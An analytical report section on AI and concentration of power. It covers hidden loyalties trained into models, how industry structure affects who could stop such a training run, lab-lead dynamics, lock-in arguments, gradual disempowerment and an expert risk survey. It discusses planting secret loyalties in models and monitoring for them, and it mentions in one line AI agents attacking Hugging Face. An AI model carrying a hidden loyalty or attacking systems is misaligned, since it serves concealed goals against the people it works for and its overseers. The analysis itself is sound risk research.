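Concentrated capital and compute increase the danger of exclusive access more than the other two dangers. According to Forethought, the cost of developing a frontier model has been growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, so fewer organisations can afford to develop one. Control of chips also matters after training, because the same model performs better when it uses more compute to work on a problem. With more compute, the score of OpenAI's o1 model on a mathematics competition rose from about 20% to about 80%. An executive who decides how a lab uses its chips could therefore have a far more capable assistant than employees using the same model.

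The effect on hidden loyalties is indirect. Finding one in a leading lab's model may take the expertise of a similarly capable lab, which no outsider will have if only one lab can afford to stay at the frontier. If there are several comparable labs, an army could use one lab's systems to monitor another's.

Who funds the labs matters least for AI workforces that are openly loyal to a leader. Many employers will want AI that obeys them, and a president could get obedient systems from a small company working with an open-weight model. But the size of the workforce would depend on compute. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably have enough compute to run millions or billions of copies of a system as efficient as a human brain.

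A leader who replaced human followers with AI would need chips instead of the soldiers earlier plotters relied on. The people who run the data centres would then be among the few who could still refuse to cooperate, so it matters whether they would know what was happening and could stop it.

### Three ways to arrange the industry

Suppose the chief executive of Alder, the invented lab, wants to build a hidden loyalty into its next model. The training run will take 100 days on all of Alder's chips. The way the industry is organised determines whether anyone outside Alder could stop the plan.

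In one version, Alder is the only frontier lab and rents a fifth of its chips from each of five suppliers. If one supplier, Birch, finds out before the run starts and withdraws its chips, training takes 125 days instead of 100. If four suppliers withdraw, it takes 500 days. The run stops only if all five withdraw. No other lab has a model good enough to check Alder's work.

Now suppose five similar labs, including Alder, all rent from Birch. Unlike Birch, the other four labs can't stop Alder's run on their own, but they can examine the model after Alder sells it, and the army can buy from them instead. If the army buys a fifth of its systems from each lab, Alder's chief executive secretly controls only a fifth of them. The weak point is Birch, because its managers could cut off four labs and give the fifth all its computing power, and a government that took over Birch could cut off any lab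 that disobeyed.

Finally, suppose Alder and Birch merge into one integrated company with no rivals. No outside supplier can interrupt the run. Its chipmaker could stop deliveries, but Alder already has the chips it needs for the next 100 days. Only the company's directors and staff could still interrupt the run. If the founders hold most of the votes, as they do at Anthropic, Meta and Alphabet, they could replace directors who objected, though Anthropic's trust complicates this. AI systems could replace the staff.

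| Industry | Suppliers that could stop the run alone | Rival labs able to check the model | Companies a plotting government must control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One lab, five suppliers | None | None | One, the lab |
| Five labs, one supplier | One | Four | One, the supplier |
| One integrated company | None | None | One, the company |

In every row, a government plotting to take power would have to control only one company. Five labs with five separate suppliers would be safer, since a plotter would have to control at least three suppliers to direct most of the compute. Having many suppliers doesn't help much if there is only one lab, nor does having many labs if one supplier can shut them all down.

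The table also assumes that suppliers know about the plot, which they probably wouldn't. A cloud provider can see from its records how much computing a lab uses but not what the lab is teaching its model, and Alder could add the hidden loyalty during a training run that it had already announced. Alder's own engineers would be more likely to notice. Suppliers are therefore most useful after someone inside raises the alarm, and only if they act early. Once the army has deployed drones that run on their own chips, disconnecting Alder from the cloud won't disable them.

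Even a supplier that had been warned might do nothing. Suppose an AI lab, Alder, pays its cloud provider, Birch, $20 million a year, and Birch also owns a tenth of Alder. Birch's managers would have a financial motive to doubt a whistleblower who warned that people at Alder were planning a coup, even if they didn't want one to happen. They could help the plotters just by waiting for stronger evidence than they would need to act against a small customer. The more able and willing a supplier is to stop a coup, the more reason the plotters have to bribe its managers or hack its systems first.

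Today's industry mixes all three arrangements. Anthropic has several large suppliers, Google and Amazon each supply more than one lab, and DeepMind belongs to the company that owns its chips. The best current protection is probably having several labs with similar abilities. Forethought wants to preserve this by avoiding a single national AI project unless other dangers make one necessary, and by keeping different stages of the business in separate companies. It even suggests discouraging AI companies from designing their own chips, though OpenAI had already begun designing its own. This advice is meant to keep labs more dependent on their suppliers.

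### Whether a small lead would grow

Rival labs can check one another only while their abilities are similar. The lab ranked first on Epoch AI's capabilities index changed often between early 2024 and mid-2026. But one lab could get far ahead if AI systems took over most AI research, because the lab with the best model would also have the best researchers.

A simple calculation helps to show when this would happen. Suppose Alder is ahead of another lab, Elm, by L months of progress at today's pace. Three things change the lead, and each is stronger when the lead is larger:

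- Alder's better model speeds up its research, which adds a fraction k of the lead each month.
- Elm copies Alder's ideas, hires its staff and studies its products, which removes a fraction c.
- Alder has to solve harder problems than Elm does, which removes a fraction d.

change in lead per month = (k − c − d) × L

The lead grows if k is larger than c + d and shrinks if k is smaller. Say Alder starts three months ahead, with c at 5% and d at 10%.

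| Benefit of the better model (k) | Monthly change in the lead | Lead after a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | −5% | 1.6 months |
| 20% | +5% | 5.4 months |
| 35% | +20% | 26.7 months |

Better AI researchers aren't enough to make Alder pull away. In the top row, they help Alder, but Elm still catches up. Above the 15% threshold, however, modest improvements in automation have very large effects.

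Extra compute can reverse the result. In the middle row, Alder's three-month lead would grow by 0.15 months in the first month. But if Elm has enough extra chips to make half a month more progress than Alder every month, it catches up in a little over seven months. If Alder started 12 months ahead, its lead would grow by 0.6 months in the first month without Elm's extra chips, which is more than the 0.5 they take away, so Elm would never catch up. Whoever allocates the chips can therefore close a small lead but perhaps not a large one. Investors usually prefer to fund the leader, which would widen the gap.

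Real labs could also change these fractions on purpose. Alder could stop selling its best models to reduce copying. Forethought warns that a lab far enough ahead might lobby for restrictions on its competitors or sabotage their training runs.

Davidson has estimated a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress at recent rates. A four-month lead would then be like the gap between GPT-2, which wrote barely coherent paragraphs, and ChatGPT. Even if the second lab automated its research four months later and then moved just as fast, nobody could have matched the leader for a time. But the estimate leaves a 60% chance of slower progress, and it applies only once AI can do all the work of AI research.

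There are good reasons to expect followers to keep up before then. Forethought reports that the computing needed for a given level of performance has been falling by two-thirds each year, which makes it cheaper to catch up. Thieves might also steal the leader's model. Forethought counts more than twenty groups that have trained near-frontier models since 2020, compared with four in the two decades before, but it thinks the forces pushing towards fewer labs are stronger.

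### How much AI research AI can do

Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. It used its own models to rate this, which is a reason for caution. OpenAI announced the same month that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in more than half of its successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

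An independent test by Kirgis and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), found less favourable results. They gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. Two case studies aren't conclusive, but they suggest that judgement is harder to automate than programming.

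A lab can also hand a lot of work to AI without moving much faster. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with four spent on programming and six on running experiments and deciding what they mean. If AI makes the programming ten times as fast, the project takes 6.4 weeks, so research is about 1.6 times as fast. Even if the programming took no time, the pace wouldn't double. More chips would shorten the experiments, which is another way compute suppliers could affect who pulls ahead.

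Neither lab has reported a sustained doubling of its pace. Epoch AI's September 2026 data show the best released models improving by about 14 points a year on its capabilities index since September 2024, with no sudden acceleration. In the calculation, k is probably rising but hasn't clearly passed c + d. This could change quickly, since Anthropic told investors in November that it might soon meet its definition of AI dramatically speeding up progress.

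### Whether anyone could keep power permanently

Most regimes end because the ruler dies, the inner circle falls out, the public revolts or another country invades. If a regime has a 1% chance of falling each year, it has an even chance of lasting 69 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the annual risk would have to be below one in a million.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do the mental work that people do, could make this kind of stability technically possible, though they don't claim it is likely. They start with how an institution could preserve its goals. People forget or reinterpret what their founders wanted, but computers can copy information exactly. If an institution keeps ten copies of its founding instructions, each with an independent 1% chance of damage in a year, and repairs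 them annually, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is one in a hundred billion billion.

This is the strongest part of the argument, but people can interpret a text differently even when its wording is preserved, as judges do with constitutions. Finnveden and colleagues propose preserving a whole mind that understands the goals, such as an AI system, and consulting an unaltered copy whenever a new question comes up. That would help, but whoever chose the questions and described the circumstances would have a lot of influence over the answers.

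The institution would also need staff who kept following the goals. AI systems could fill this role, since they don't age and the institution could regularly compare each one with a stored original and reset any that had drifted. This assumes that people can reliably give an AI system the goals they intend. Labs can't do so yet, as OpenAI learned when its agents attacked Hugging Face. If the ruler got this wrong, the regime might still be permanent, but it would serve goals that nobody had chosen. Resetting the systems whenever they changed their minds could also make them handle new situations badly, while letting them learn could allow them to drift.

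Finally, the institution would have to survive disasters and enemies. It could protect itself from earthquakes and epidemics by keeping copies in many places. Enemies are harder to protect against, and the argument depends on the institution having overwhelming economic and military power, or on most of the world's powerful states agreeing to set it up. Someone who seized Washington, for example, wouldn't control China's nuclear weapons. Forethought thinks very rapid AI progress might give one country that kind of dominance, but a small lead would have to grow into an enormous one, and there is little evidence for this so far.

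Permanence can be good. A rule against slavery or military coups could also last for a million years, and most people would be glad of it. Grey and Segerie worry about societies making their moral views permanent before they have had time to improve them. A society that did this in 1700 would have preserved some terrible views.

The claim that a dictatorship could last millions of years is therefore the most speculative part of the case for worry, but much of the case doesn't depend on it. A dictator with an obedient AI army could kill millions of people over twenty years, even if the regime eventually fell.

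### Losing power without a coup

People could also lose control over their societies without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people. Workers can strike, customers can buy elsewhere, and states need citizens to pay taxes and serve in the army. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people's interests. For example, if AI companies came to do most of the work and pay most of the tax in a country that now relies on taxes on wages, ministers would have more reason to please the companies than the voters, even if every election were fair.

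Breaking up concentrated power would do less to stop businesses from replacing workers with AI than to prevent a coup. Five labs with five suppliers can watch one another for plots, but competition gives every business a reason to replace its workers before its rivals do. Who owned the companies would matter more, because shareholders would receive income that used to go to workers. Selling shares to the public would spread that income more widely, but founders who kept most of the votes would still control the companies.

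Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, describe another way wealth could collect in a few hands without anyone planning it. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. A newspaper that spends $10,000 on an investigation earns little if an AI company can summarise the findings for free. Companies with enough capital can still profit from the information, and they become stronger each time they combine. The extreme result would be a "capital singularity", in which a few owners, or even one, hold most financial and market power. As a remedy, Vincent, Prewitt and Li propose that journalists, researchers and artists bargain as a group over how AI companies use their work.

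The extreme version seems unlikely because cheap copying harms the leading AI companies too. Vincent and colleagues note that labs train models on the output of competitors' models, which helps the followers catch up. But the milder claim, that AI will move income from people who produce information to people who own computers, is plausible even if no single company dominates.

Gradual disempowerment is also easier to resist than a coup, at least early on, when voters still have the influence to tax AI companies and distribute the money. Norway became rich from oil and its government still answers to voters, although it was already a stable democracy when it found the oil. The hardest part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument to establish is that the process would become irreversible before enough people objected. Unlike a coup, however, a slow loss of influence may have no obvious culprit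 and no obvious moment for people to object.

### How experts rate the risk

The largest recent survey on this subject is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts answered anonymously, saw one another's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own, a format known as a Delphi study. They assessed 24 risks over the following five years. For each risk in their own field, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

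Experts who estimated the risk from power centralization gave it, on average, an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies added no new safeguards (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%). Their average estimate fell to 11% if governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Among all the experts, 23.5% listed power centralization as one of the three risks that concerned them most, second only to weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8%.

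The 18% covers more than coups, because the full category is "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", which includes a sharp rise in inequality. Harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something like democracy. A $100 billion loss is far less serious than the catastrophes in this report. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent, and that "authoritarian lock-in" might belong with harms that kill more than 100 million people.

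The sample probably pushed the estimates up as well. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, only 163 completed the survey, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer questions about its dangers. The experts also had no record of accurate forecasting, and earlier research found that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Forecasters in tournaments that used a much stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths, estimated a 0.01% to 0.35% chance of one by 2030.

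The comparison between risks is more useful than the percentages themselves, because similar people rated all the risks on the same scale. The experts thought practical safeguards would cut the chance of catastrophe from competition between AI developers by more than half, from about 17% to 7%, but the chance from power centralization by only about two fifths. One of them thought the problem would persist because "the same entities developing AI are often best positioned to capture its benefits".
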